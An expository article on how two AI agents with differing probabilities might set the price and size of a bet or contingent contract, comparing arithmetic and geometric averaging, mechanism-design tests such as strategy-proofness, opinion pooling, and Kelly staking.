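# Choosing the terms of trade between AI agents whose beliefs disagree

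## What two agents settle when they disagree about a probability

Two parties that assign different probabilities to the same event can make a bet from which each expects to profit. If one thinks rain is very likely and the other thinks it is a toss-up, some odds between those two opinions will look favorable to both. Usually many combinations of odds and stakes are acceptable to both, so they still have to choose one. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed rules for making the choice. Some are simple enough to use between friends. Others come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for people who may hide or misreport what they know. AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, face the same problem and can apply such a rule exactly and thousands of times.

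### Credence, price and odds

An agent's credence in an event is the probability it assigns to that event. One classical way to measure a credence is to offer the agent a bet. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence *x* in rain expects to receive £*x* from this bet on average, so it should pay at most £*x* for it. The price in pounds at which the agent switches from buying the bet to selling it is therefore its credence.

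A bet of this kind is a claim that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The price of the claim fixes the odds. At a price of 0.75, the buyer either loses 0.75 or gains 0.25, which a bookmaker would write as 3 to 1 on. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) converts a racetrack bet the same way. Seven dollars on a horse at 4 to 1 against wins $28 or loses $7, as would 35 claims at $0.20 each.

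The seller of a claim is betting against the event. At a price of 0.75, the seller collects 0.75 immediately and pays 1 if the event happens, so it risks 0.25 to win 0.75. This is the same bet as paying 0.25 for a claim that pays 1 if the event doesn't happen. The price therefore gives the odds for both sides.

An agent's stake is what it loses if the bet goes against it. For each claim, the buyer's stake is the price and the seller's is one minus the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* instead uses "stake" for both sides' money combined, in a form of bet it takes from the probabilist Bruno de Finetti.

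### A holds 0.9, B holds 0.5

Suppose agent A has a credence of 0.9 in some event and agent B has a credence of 0.5, and A buys claims from B at a price *p*. A values each claim at 0.9 and so expects to gain 0.9 − *p*. B receives *p* and expects to pay out 0.5 on average, so it expects to gain *p* − 0.5. These are the agents' subjective gains, meaning the profit each expects when it calculates with its own credence. Both are positive at any price between 0.5 and 0.9. Their sum is

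(0.9 − *p*) + (*p* − 0.5) = 0.4,

and the price has dropped out. Whatever the two agents agree on, they share 0.4 per claim, the gap between their credences. The price only decides who gets how much of it.

| Price | Odds | A's subjective gain per claim | B's subjective gain per claim | A's gain as a share of its stake | B's gain as a share of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
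| 0.60 | 3 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.643 | 9 to 5 | 0.257 | 0.143 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 7 to 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 12.5% | 150% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% | 400% |

Any money A wins comes from B, and the 0.4 appears only because the sum uses two different probabilities for one event. If the true probability were 0.8 and the price 0.7, A would win an average of 0.1 per claim from B. Aldous and Bruss work out who profits over many such bets, assuming that the price is the midpoint of the two credences, that both bettors' estimates are right on average, and that the number of claims grows with the bettors' disagreement. A's average profit is then proportional to the variance of B's errors minus the variance of A's. So the more accurate bettor wins money from the less accurate one on average, even though both expected to profit.

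The two agents settle the size of a bet, meaning the number of claims, as well as its price. At a price of 0.7, a bet of 10 claims has A staking 7 against B's 3, and each expects to gain 2. A bet of 100 claims multiplies the stakes and expected gains by ten. People overlook size even though its importance seems obvious. The forum post *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* reports a small quiz about an event you think is 80% likely. Tom offers a bet that risks 3 for every 2 you could win, Ophelia offers one that risks 3 for every 1, and neither has said how much money is involved. Of 34 people, 18 chose Tom and 11 suspected a trick. Only five correctly answered that the question doesn't give enough information to choose. Tom's odds are better, but Ophelia's bet has the higher expected profit if your stake in it is more than five times as large.

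Since no agent can risk unlimited sums, many rules require each one to set a ceiling, the most it agrees to risk, before anyone states a credence. If A and B each have a ceiling of 100, then at a price of 0.7 A reaches its ceiling after about 143 claims, when B has only 43 at risk, and their subjective gains sum to 57. At a price of 0.5, the same ceilings allow 200 claims and the gains sum to 80, all of which goes to A. The price divides the gain between the agents and the size of the bet scales it, but once a ceiling binds, changing the price also changes the size.

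Subjective gain also counts money at face value, which is a simplification. In one of the textbook's exercises, someone who owns £1 in total and has a credence of one half in rain can pay £0.40 for a claim on it. The expected profit is 10 pence. But if the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed, winning adds 0.47 and losing subtracts 0.51, so the bet is a bad one. The difference hardly matters when stakes are small relative to an agent's wealth, but it matters a great deal when they are large, which is why the Kelly rule sets stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

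### A delivery clause that is a bet

Bets of this sort appear in commerce under other names. Let A now act for a supplier and B for a buyer, and let the event be that a shipment of parts arrives by 1 March. A puts the probability at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.5. B wants a discount for the risk of delay, but A sees no reason to give one. They could argue about the date, or they could raise the contract price by $3,000 and add a clause under which the supplier pays the buyer $10,000 if the parts come late.

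The supplier is then $3,000 better off if the shipment is on time and $7,000 worse off if it is late. Its agent values the clause at 0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 7,000 = $2,000. The buyer's agent calculates 0.5 × 7,000 − 0.5 × 3,000, also $2,000. The clause is the same trade as 10,000 claims on punctual delivery at a price of 0.7, so when the agents negotiate the penalty and the surcharge, they are negotiating the number of claims and their price. Such a clause makes the agreement a contingent contract, one whose payments or duties depend on the outcome of an uncertain event.

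The example leaves out the harm that a delay would do to the buyer even without a penalty, which the penalty helps insure against. It also ignores the supplier's ability to influence the date. A bet can change the probability it is about. In a case from the textbook, someone is confident that they will buy no bets today. They should still not pay close to £1 for a bet that pays £1 if they buy none, because buying it would make them lose.

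### Tests for a rule

A rule for choosing terms takes the two agents' stated credences, and usually their ceilings, and returns a price and a size. Research on wagering mechanisms, which are one-shot betting schemes run by formula, has produced a fairly standard set of tests for such rules. Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* gives most of these tests.

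The most basic requirement is that both sides must be willing: an agent that reports honestly should not expect, by its own credence, to lose. The literature calls this "individually rational". Some schemes ensure it by letting people decline the bet. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) describes a game in which one friend seals a probability of 0.5 in a box and the other announces 0.3. They open the box and take the average, 0.4, as the price, and either may still decline. For A and B, any price from 0.5 to 0.9 meets the requirement.

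A rule is budget-balanced if the payments among the agents sum to zero, so no outsider has to subsidise the bet. The drawback, as Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) note in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, is that one agent can gain only if another risks losing. A sponsor who wanted the forecasts badly enough could pay both agents for accuracy and spare them the risk, but such sponsors are rare, and Freeman and Pennock observe that nearly all betting systems in use tax the bettors.

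A rule is strategy-proof if no agent expects to gain by misstating its credence, whatever the others report. Suppose a rule sets the price halfway between the two reports, and A believes 0.9 while B believes 0.5. If both report honestly, the price is 0.7 and A expects to gain 0.2 per claim. If A reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to 0.55 and A expects to gain 0.35. The lie raises A's expected profit for any fixed number of claims. Aldous and Bruss call the midpoint bet "a gentleman's bet" and remark in a footnote that someone who was not a gentleman might consider misstating the probability.

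The last standard test is Pareto optimality. Terms are Pareto optimal if no change would improve them for one agent, by its own credence, without making another worse off by its own. Suppose A and B have ceilings of 100 and a rule gives them 10 claims at 0.7. Both would gladly take ten more, so the rule fails. It would pass if it kept adding claims until one of them reached its ceiling. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, found that the strategy-proof schemes that existed at the time failed in this way, leaving agents with much of their budget unused when more trade would have suited both sides. Bookmakers and racetracks instead let people trade as much as they like and tolerate some misreporting because, as Freeman and Pennock argue, a scheme that produces little trade attracts few bettors.

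Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan proved that no wagering mechanism can pass all four tests at once. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) later showed in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* that the proof covers only deterministic rules, and that some lotteries pass all four tests.

### Three senses of "fair"

People also want the terms to be fair, but "fair" has several meanings, and they do not all lead to the same price.

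Fair terms may be those that give each agent the same expected gain, judged by its own beliefs. For A and B, that means a price of 0.7, the midpoint of their probabilities, where each expects to gain 0.2 per claim. *Fair betting odds and Prediction Market prices*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a betting system called Yootles that worked this way. Two people entered their estimates, and the software set the odds at the arithmetic mean. Its developer, Dan Reeves, justified this by arguing that fairness requires both parties to expect the same gain.

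A might object that at 0.7 it risks 70 cents for an expected gain of 20, while B risks only 30 for the same gain. On a second reading, fairness means equal proportional gain, where each agent's subjective gain is the same fraction of its stake. Setting (0.9 − *p*)/*p* equal to (*p* − 0.5)/(1 − *p*) gives *p* = 9/14, or about 0.643, and both agents then expect a return of 40%. The two readings differ by almost six cents per claim, and the arithmetic can't settle which is right. An agent that must ration its capital across many bets has good reason to care about return on stake, but an agent with plenty of idle money has little.

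Economists have a third notion of fairness, envy-freeness, which means that neither side prefers the other's position to its own. Freeman and Pennock apply it to betting pools, where it can rule out unequal prices. If two agents both put the probability at 0.9, but one paid 0.6 for its claims and the other paid 0.8, the second would prefer the first's position. With only two agents, the test rules out almost nothing. B gains whatever A loses, so if A expects to gain 0.2 from its own side, it must expect to lose 0.2 from B's. Any budget-balanced bet that both are willing to make is therefore envy-free, whether the price is 0.51 or 0.7, so envy-freeness cannot help A and B choose a price.

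### Why software agents make the question practical

Much of this has stayed theoretical for people, because few buyers could say whether they think a delay is 30% or 50% likely, and fewer would let a formula turn that number into a contract. Betting theorists got around this difficulty by imagining a proxy for each bettor. Freeman and Pennock build on Eisenberg and Gale's 1959 analysis of parimutuel betting, in which the winners split the pool. They interpret it by supposing that each proxy knows its bettor's true probabilities and moves the money between outcomes as the odds shift. The proxy was a device for a proof, but an AI agent with access to a market could do the same job, and some agents now have that access. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that the investing app Public lets its users deploy AI agents to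 trade on real-world events, or to use prediction-market data as a signal for the rest of a portfolio.

A software agent can state its credence as a number, and the betting measure provides a way to check that number against the prices at which the agent actually buys and sells. Two agents can also submit their credences and ceilings to a shared program that computes the terms, with neither able to revise its figures after seeing the other's. They can commit in advance to whatever terms the program returns, whereas the friends with the sealed box, who cannot revise their numbers either, can still walk away once they see the odds. Software can trade often, which makes it worth collecting an expected gain of a few cents that no human would open a negotiation for. Frequent trading also makes a badly chosen rule more costly, because a loophole that earns a liar one cent per bet hardly matters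 between friends but earns a program $10,000 over a million bets.

These calculations all assume that A still holds 0.9 after hearing that B holds 0.5. That is a strong assumption, since B's number might be evidence of something A does not know. Most work on wagering mechanisms makes the same assumption, treating bettors as people who "agree to disagree". Chen and colleagues regard fixed beliefs and full updating as two extremes and think real bettors are closer to the fixed end. It is less clear whether this is also true of AI agents. For now, A and B keep their credences; a later section examines what happens to the trade if they learn from each other's offers.

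## Setting the odds at an average of the two beliefs

If A stays at 0.9 and B at 0.5, an obvious way to pick a price is to average the two numbers. The arithmetic mean gives a price of 0.70, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.75, and either can be defended as an equal split. In the delivery clause, using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean would cut the supplier's surcharge from $3,000 to $2,500 for the same $10,000 penalty.

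### Equal differences or equal ratios

Write *a* and *b* for the two credences and *p* for the price. If the agents' subjective gains per claim must be equal, then

*a* − *p* = *p* − *b*, so *p* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

For A and B, the midpoint is 0.70, as in the earlier table, and each expects to gain 0.2 per claim. The number of claims multiplies both expected gains equally, so it doesn't affect the odds. The agents' credences that the event won't happen are 0.1 and 0.5, and averaging those instead gives 0.3, which is the same bet.

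The other average is the geometric mean of the two agents' odds, where an agent's odds are its credence divided by one minus that credence. A's odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and B's are 0.5/0.5 = 1. Their geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3, and odds of 3 to 1 mean a price of 0.75. The agreed odds are then a third of A's and three times B's. The expected gains are no longer equal, at 0.15 per claim for A and 0.25 for B.

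It helps to break each agent's gain into what it expects to win and what it expects to lose, per claim.

| Price | A expects to win | A expects to lose | B expects to win | B expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

At the arithmetic mean, 0.70, expected winnings exceed expected losses by 0.2 for both agents. At the geometric mean, 0.75, expected winnings are three times expected losses for both. An agent that wants money will usually care more about the difference, because that is its expected profit, so equalising the ratio needs some other justification.

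### A bet as an exchange of two goods

*On Fair Compromise in Price Matching Engines* (Kaye, 2014) considers software for currency-style trading that pairs a buyer with a seller when the buyer's highest acceptable price is above the seller's lowest. It measures each side's benefit as the ratio of what that side ends up with to what it would have had at its own worst acceptable price. If the buyer's limit is 9 and the seller's is 1, a trade at price *p* gives the buyer 9/*p* times as much as at its limit and the seller *p*/1 times as much. These ratios are equal only when *p* is 3, the geometric mean of the two limits.

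A bet fits this description if we treat it as a trade between two goods, dollars paid only if the event happens (dollars-if-event) and dollars paid only if it doesn't (dollars-if-not). A values a dollar-if-event at 0.9 and a dollar-if-not at 0.1, so it would give up as many as nine dollars-if-not for one dollar-if-event. B values the two equally, so it would trade them one for one. At a rate of three dollars-if-not per dollar-if-event, A gets three dollars-if-event for nine dollars-if-not, when it would have accepted one. B gets three dollars-if-not for one dollar-if-event, when it also would have accepted one.

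Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same rate whichever good serves as the currency. The arithmetic mean of 9 and 1 is 5, which makes the price of a claim 0.833. But the agents could equally quote their limits in dollars-if-event per dollar-if-not, as 1/9 and 1. The arithmetic mean of those is 5/9, which makes the price 0.643. This is also the equal-return price from the earlier table, but only because B's credence is one half. The geometric mean of 1/9 and 1 is 1/3, the same rate as before. Kaye makes this point about currency pairs, and adds that the arithmetic mean favours the party with the lower price, here the seller.

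Kaye's argument is a good reason not to take the arithmetic mean of odds, but a much weaker reason not to take the arithmetic mean of probabilities, which already gives the same bet whether the agents price the event or its opposite. The argument also depends on choosing the right pair of goods. If A and B see themselves as trading claims on the event for ordinary cash, their limits are 0.9 and 0.5, and the geometric mean is 0.671. For claims against the event, it is √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224. The two prices add up to 0.894 instead of 1, so they don't describe a single bet. The geometric rule works only once the agents have agreed to count in conditional dollars, and someone who keeps accounts in ordinary dollars has no obvious reason to agree.

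Using the geometric mean creates a further problem when there are three possible outcomes. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025), a survey of ways to combine credences, gives an example with two forecasters. Rodrigo has credences of 1/6 in heavy rain, 1/3 in light rain and 1/2 in no rain. Stefan has credences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome and rescaling so that the three sum to one gives "no rain" about 0.515. If the two kinds of rain are merged into one outcome, "no rain" gets 0.5 again. A price of 0.515 wouldn't work for a bet on no rain, because both forecasters would want to sell at it and neither would buy. Arithmetic means give 0.5 however finely the agents divide the outcomes. A supplier and a buyer who want to price delivery in each of several weeks would have the same problem with geometric means.

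### Thirty per cent against 99.9

Both averages came up in the discussion of *Fair betting odds and Prediction Market prices*, Chris Hibbert's blog post about the Yootles betting system. Hibbert accepted Dan Reeves's case for the arithmetic mean as the fair price, but thought that Bayesians, people who revise their credences by the rules of probability, would combine their estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

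For ordinary disagreements, the choice of average makes little difference. With estimates of 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 57%. The two averages differ more when someone is nearly certain. In the comments, Hibbert imagined Ann at 30% and Bob at 99.9%. The arithmetic mean is about 65%, so Bob puts up 65 cents against Ann's 35, and each expects to gain about 35 cents. It bothered Hibbert that the price would hardly move if Bob went from allowing a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong to one in a million, a huge change in what Bob claims to know.

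The geometric mean does move as Bob becomes surer. It gives a price of about 0.87 when he is 99% sure, 0.954 at 99.9%, and 0.998 when he sees only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. But the surer Bob is, the less he expects to gain from the bet, until almost the entire gain goes to Ann. At 0.954, Ann expects to gain 65 cents per claim and Bob less than five. Hibbert conceded that the geometric mean might be the better estimate while giving the bettors very unequal expected payoffs.

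One commenter objected that a program that takes a mean is no evidence of what bettors find fair, and a request followed for data on the odds people choose. David Pennock, whose work on wagering mechanisms appeared above, objected to the other half of the argument. He wrote that the right way for a Bayesian to learn from someone else's estimate depends on how the Bayesian models that person's beliefs. He and Michael Wellman had built a model in which the right answer was an arithmetic average.

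Reeves and Bethany Soule replied with three examples about drawing balls from urns. In the first, Alice draws ten balls and finds four red, while Bob draws ten others and finds six red. Pooling the draws gives ten red out of twenty, which matches the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean of the odds also gives 50%, so this example doesn't favor either method. Had Alice found two red balls, pooling would still match the arithmetic mean, at 40%, while the geometric mean would give 38%. In the second example, Alice and Bob want to know whether every ball is red. Alice has seen only red balls and is fairly confident that they all are, but Bob has drawn a blue one. The probability must be zero, which the geometric mean gives and the arithmetic mean doesn't.

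The last urn holds two balls, and the chance that both are red starts at 25%. Alice draws a red ball and puts it back, which raises her credence to 50%. Bob does the same and also arrives at 50%. Given both draws, the correct credence is two thirds. Neither average gives that, since every average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

The urn example shows that dividing the gain from a disagreement and working out what two opinions jointly imply are different problems, which the discussion had blurred together. Alice and Bob have the same credence, so they have nothing to bet about, yet the best combination of their opinions is higher than that credence. A good answer to one problem may therefore be useless for the other.

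### What two opinions jointly imply

How to combine two probabilities depends on where they came from. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions under which each common formula is exactly right, and check the results by simulation. The arithmetic mean is right when the two numbers are probabilities for different readings of a question and nobody knows which reading applies. Suppose "arrives by 1 March" could mean reaching the port or reaching the buyer's factory. If A's 0.9 is right for the port, B's 0.5 is right for the factory, and the two readings are equally likely, then the probability is 0.7.

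If the agents instead started from a shared credence of 0.5 and then saw independent evidence, they should multiply their odds. For A and B that gives 9 × 1 = 9, a credence of 0.9. B is still at 0.5, so its evidence doesn't change the combined odds. If both had started at 0.3, B's rise to 0.5 would be evidence for the event, and the correction that Tammet and colleagues give for the shared starting point would put the combined odds at 21 to 1, a credence of about 0.95. The geometric mean is exact in a more unusual case, where both agents exaggerate by reporting the square of the odds their evidence supports. A's evidence then supports odds of only 3, while B's still supports odds of 1, so the combined odds are 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75.

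Some of these answers would make bad prices. At 0.9, A gains nothing from the bet, and at 0.95 it expects to lose. Conversely, a price that works between A and B can be a bad one if they form a partnership and use their combined credence to trade with outsiders. If the partnership buys claims at 0.7, B thinks it is overpaying by 0.2 on each one. Elkin and Pettigrew count this kind of regret against both averages as rules for groups. But when A buys from B at 0.7, B expects to profit by the 0.2 it thinks A is overpaying.

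Averaging log odds is attractive for shared forecasts because agents who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is get the same result whether they pool their odds before or after learning it. Suppose A and B hear of a port strike and agree that such news is three times as likely if the shipment is going to be late. By Bayes' rule, each divides its odds of on-time arrival by three. A's odds fall from 9 to 3, a credence of 0.75, and B's from 1 to 1/3, a credence of 0.25. The geometric mean of the new odds is 1, a credence of 0.5. If they had pooled first, their odds would have been 3, and dividing by three would again have given 1. The results match because changing both agents' odds by the same factor changes their geometric mean by that factor too.

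The order of averaging and updating matters with the arithmetic mean. Averaging after the news gives 0.5. Averaging beforehand gives 0.7, or 7 to 3, and the strike reduces that to 7 to 9, a credence of about 0.44. Statisticians call a rule "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for combining probability distributions drawn from language models, adopts logarithmic pooling mainly for this reason. The weights on the agents' log odds have to sum to one, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains. Multiplying A's odds by B's would count the strike twice.

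Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a pooling rule needs this property. In their example, two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. Daniel is confident that she won, Fang is confident that she lost, and the newspaper reports that she won. It seems natural to then give Daniel's opinion about today's race more weight. A theorem they attribute to Raiffa shows that linear pooling, which takes an arithmetic average, does this when the group pools first and updates afterwards. In the port strike example, the 0.44 is likewise an average of 0.75 and 0.25 with a weight of 0.375 on A and 0.625 on B, because B had thought bad news more likely. On this view, the geometric mean has a shortcoming because it leaves the weights unchanged.

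Practical experience mostly favours log odds for forecasting. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts who call something very unlikely, though plain averaging often beats more elaborate methods. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, disagrees, using the example of one expert who says 1% and another who says 10% when you don't know which to trust. Averaging probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging log odds gives about 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and you can't tell which, 5.5% is correct, for the same reason that 0.7 was correct for the ambiguous delivery date.

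### Bargaining over a shared number

Two agents may need a shared credence even if neither changes its mind, for instance because they have to plan together. The philosopher Robert Williams treats this as a negotiation in *Solving the epistemic bargaining problem* (2020). Each agent wants the shared credence to be accurate, as measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A expects that adopting a shared credence *x* instead of its own 0.9 would worsen the score by (*x* − 0.9)² on average. B, whose own credence is 0.5, expects a loss of (*x* − 0.5)². Failing to agree also leaves each agent worse off, by an amount *δ* that may differ between them.

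Williams then applies John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement:

(*δ*<sub>A</sub> − (*x* − 0.9)²) × (*δ*<sub>B</sub> − (*x* − 0.5)²).

If both agents would lose the same amount from failure, and that amount is large enough that each would accept any number between their credences, the shared number is the arithmetic mean of the two credences, 0.7. If one agent would lose less, the shared number moves toward that agent's credence. For example, if A would lose 0.5 and B would lose 0.25, the shared number is about 0.64.

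The result doesn't carry over to three agents. With two at 1, one at 0, and a loss of 1 for each if they fail to agree, Williams gets 0.602, while the mean would be 0.667. The result also relies on the Brier score. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds that squared distance naturally pairs with linear pooling, and a logarithmic measure of distance with geometric pooling, so choosing the Brier score already leans toward the arithmetic mean. Finally, Williams's agents bargain only over accuracy and don't pay each other anything, so their settling on 0.7 is no argument for 0.7 as the price of a bet.

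### How to cheat an average

The midpoint works rather well for dividing the gain from a two-outcome bet, but only if A and B have told the truth about their beliefs. Reeves returned to the discussion years later and admitted that the argument for the arithmetic mean "totally sweeps under the rug the incentive compatibility question", meaning the question of whether each party does best by being honest.

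In the earlier example, A gained by lying when the number of claims was fixed. It gains even more by lying if its stake is fixed instead. Suppose A stakes 1. If both agents are honest, the price is 0.70, and A gets 1.43 claims and a subjective gain of 0.29. If A instead reports 0.52, the price falls to 0.51 and the same stake buys 1.96 claims. Each claim is worth 0.39 more to A than it costs, so A's subjective gain rises to 0.76, while B's falls from 0.29 to 0.02. B will still take the bet because the terms look slightly favourable to it.

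Part of A's extra profit comes from a bigger bet, in which B has to risk 0.96 instead of 0.43. If B refuses to risk more than 0.43, A gets only 0.87 claims at the lower price, but its subjective gain is still 0.34, so A still does better by lying.

A less brazen lie also raises the liar's expected gain. In *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem thinks rain is 80% likely and Baani thinks it is 60% likely, and they agree to risk at most $10. Honest reports would give each an expected gain of $1.43. Artem instead waits until Baani has given her probability and then says 65%. His expected gain rises to $2.80 and hers drops to $0.40.

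Switching to the geometric mean doesn't help. If A reports 0.52, the geometric price is also about 0.51, and A has even more to gain by lying, because an honest report would have earned it only 0.20 on a stake of 1. A can gain by lying under any average that puts some weight on its report, because it is buying and can lower the price by moving its report toward B's.

A can lose by understating its belief too much. If it reports 0.52 and B turns out to hold 0.6, the formula makes A sell, at 0.56, claims it values at 0.9. Both agents can lose if both misreport. Suppose A reports 0.6 and B, which believes 0.5 but hopes to sell at a high price, reports 0.8. The midpoint is still 0.7, as it would be with honest reports, but now A sells to B, and each expects to lose 0.2 per claim.

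Sealing the reports makes these mistakes more likely, but honest reporting still isn't the most profitable choice. Suppose A's credence is 0.9 and it considers every credence from 0 to 1 equally likely for B. B reports honestly, the bet is for one claim, and A can walk away if the formula would make it the seller. If A reports *r*, its expected gain is 0.9*r* − 0.75*r*². A therefore does best by reporting 0.6, which gives it an expected gain of 0.27, compared with 0.20 if it reports 0.9. The lie also prevents some trades that would benefit both agents. If B's credence is 0.7, an honest A would buy at 0.8 and both would expect to gain, but if A reports 0.6 there is no bet. The forum post *Even Odds* proposes keeping the midpoint but shrinking the bet as the two reports get closer, so that A gets a better price only by accepting a smaller bet.

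## Sizing the stakes by the Kelly rule

Averaging two credences gives a price but not the number of claims to trade. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, which determines the size of its bet at any price. If A and B both follow the rule, there is only one price at which A wants to buy exactly as many claims as B wants to sell, so the rule fixes both the price and the number of claims. If A and B have equal wealth, that price is 0.70, which is again the arithmetic mean of their credences.

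### Why the logarithm

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire and can still bet on them at even money. Suppose the wire is right 90% of the time. Staking everything on every game maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which after ten games is 357 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the 35% chance of ten straight wins. Otherwise the gambler is broke, and a gambler who keeps staking everything is certain to go broke eventually.

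If the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction *f* of current wealth, each win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. Over a long run, the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by

0.9 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.1 ln(1 − *f*),

which is largest at *f* = 0.8. Nine wins and one loss then multiply wealth by about 40. Kelly showed that this gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

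The logarithm appears because repeated bets multiply wealth, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums whose average per bet settles down over time. Kelly insisted that the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money, so his argument differs from Bernoulli's. He also pointed out that it applies only when the gambler can reinvest his winnings. If the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week and no reinvestment, he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected profit. An AI agent that gets a fixed allowance for each contract and returns its winnings to its user is in much the same position.

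An agent whose credence *c* is higher than the claim's price *p* should stake the fraction (*c* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of its wealth on buying claims. If its credence is lower than the price, it should sell claims, staking the fraction (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

### Two Kelly bettors and one price

The agent can reach the same stakes more easily by spending all its wealth on claims for and against the event, in proportion to its credences. In Kelly's words, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" With a wealth of 1, A spends 0.9 on claims for the event and 0.1 on claims against it. A claim for the event and a claim against it together pay 1 whatever happens, so each such pair is equivalent to cash, and A's remaining claims are its Kelly bet.

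B, also with a wealth of 1, spends 0.5 each way. Between them the agents spend 1.4 on the event and 0.6 against it, and the total of 2 is enough to pay out on two claims of either kind. Two claims on the event for 1.4 makes 0.70 each. If the agents' wealths are *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> and their credences *a* and *b*, the price is

*p* = (*w*<sub>A</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>B</sub>*b*)/(*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>),

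the arithmetic mean of the credences weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this for any number of bettors.

At 0.70, A ends up with 0.952 claims after cancelling the pairs. It stakes 0.667 to win 0.286, while B stakes 0.286 to win 0.667. Each expects a profit of 0.19 by its own credence. Their expected growth, though, is unequal:

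A: 0.9 ln(1.286) + 0.1 ln(0.333) = 0.116

B: 0.5 ln(0.714) + 0.5 ln(1.667) = 0.087

A should value the bet as much as a guaranteed 12% increase in its wealth, and B as much as a guaranteed 9% increase. In this example, agents with equal wealth therefore have equal expected profits but unequal growth.

Unequal wealth changes the terms a good deal more.

| A's wealth | B's wealth | Price | A's stake | B's stake | A's expected log growth | B's expected log growth |
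|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.226 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.500 | 0.375 | 0.037 | 0.223 |

The richer agent pulls the price towards its own credence, which makes each unit it stakes less profitable. When A has three times B's wealth, it stakes more than twice as much as when their wealth is equal, yet its expected profit falls from 0.190 to 0.188. The poorer agent gets almost all the growth.

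The Kelly rule also sets very large stakes. The delivery clause, with its $10,000 penalty and $3,000 surcharge, is the size the rule would choose if the supplier and buyer had $10,500 each. If each had $1 million, the supplier would stake $667,000 on one shipment. Few firms would allow that, so in practice "wealth" would have to mean a budget for this kind of bet, and the agent could not stake more than that budget.

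If both agents are honest, the rule does well on the tests in the first section. Both expect their wealth to grow, the payments sum to zero, and no other price and size would give both faster growth. But the rule isn't strategy-proof.

### Wealth as a weight on beliefs

Suppose A and B start with 1 each and the shipment arrives on time. A then has 1.286 and B has 0.714, or 64% and 36% of the total. Suppose also that an observer had given each agent an even chance of having the right probability. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each agent's chance by the probability that agent gave to what happened, 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and rescales. The new chances are also 64% and 36%. If the shipment is late, both calculations give 17% for A and 83% for B.

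If the agents bet on a second shipment without changing their credences, the price will be 0.757 if the first arrived on time and 0.567 if it arrived late. The price moves as a Bayesian's estimate would.

Beygelzimer and colleagues use this to compare the price with the best individual bettor over many rounds. They measure errors by log loss, the natural logarithm of one over the probability given to the actual outcome. A bettor's share of the total wealth equals its starting share multiplied by e to the power of the market's total loss minus the bettor's. Since no share can exceed 1, the market's total loss can exceed that of a bettor with starting share *w* by at most ln(1/*w*). If A and B start with equal wealth, the limit is ln 2, about 0.69, regardless of the number of bets or their outcomes.

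They also simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and had fixed, randomly chosen credences, betting on an event with a true probability of one half. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, wealth had become concentrated among bettors with credences near two thirds.

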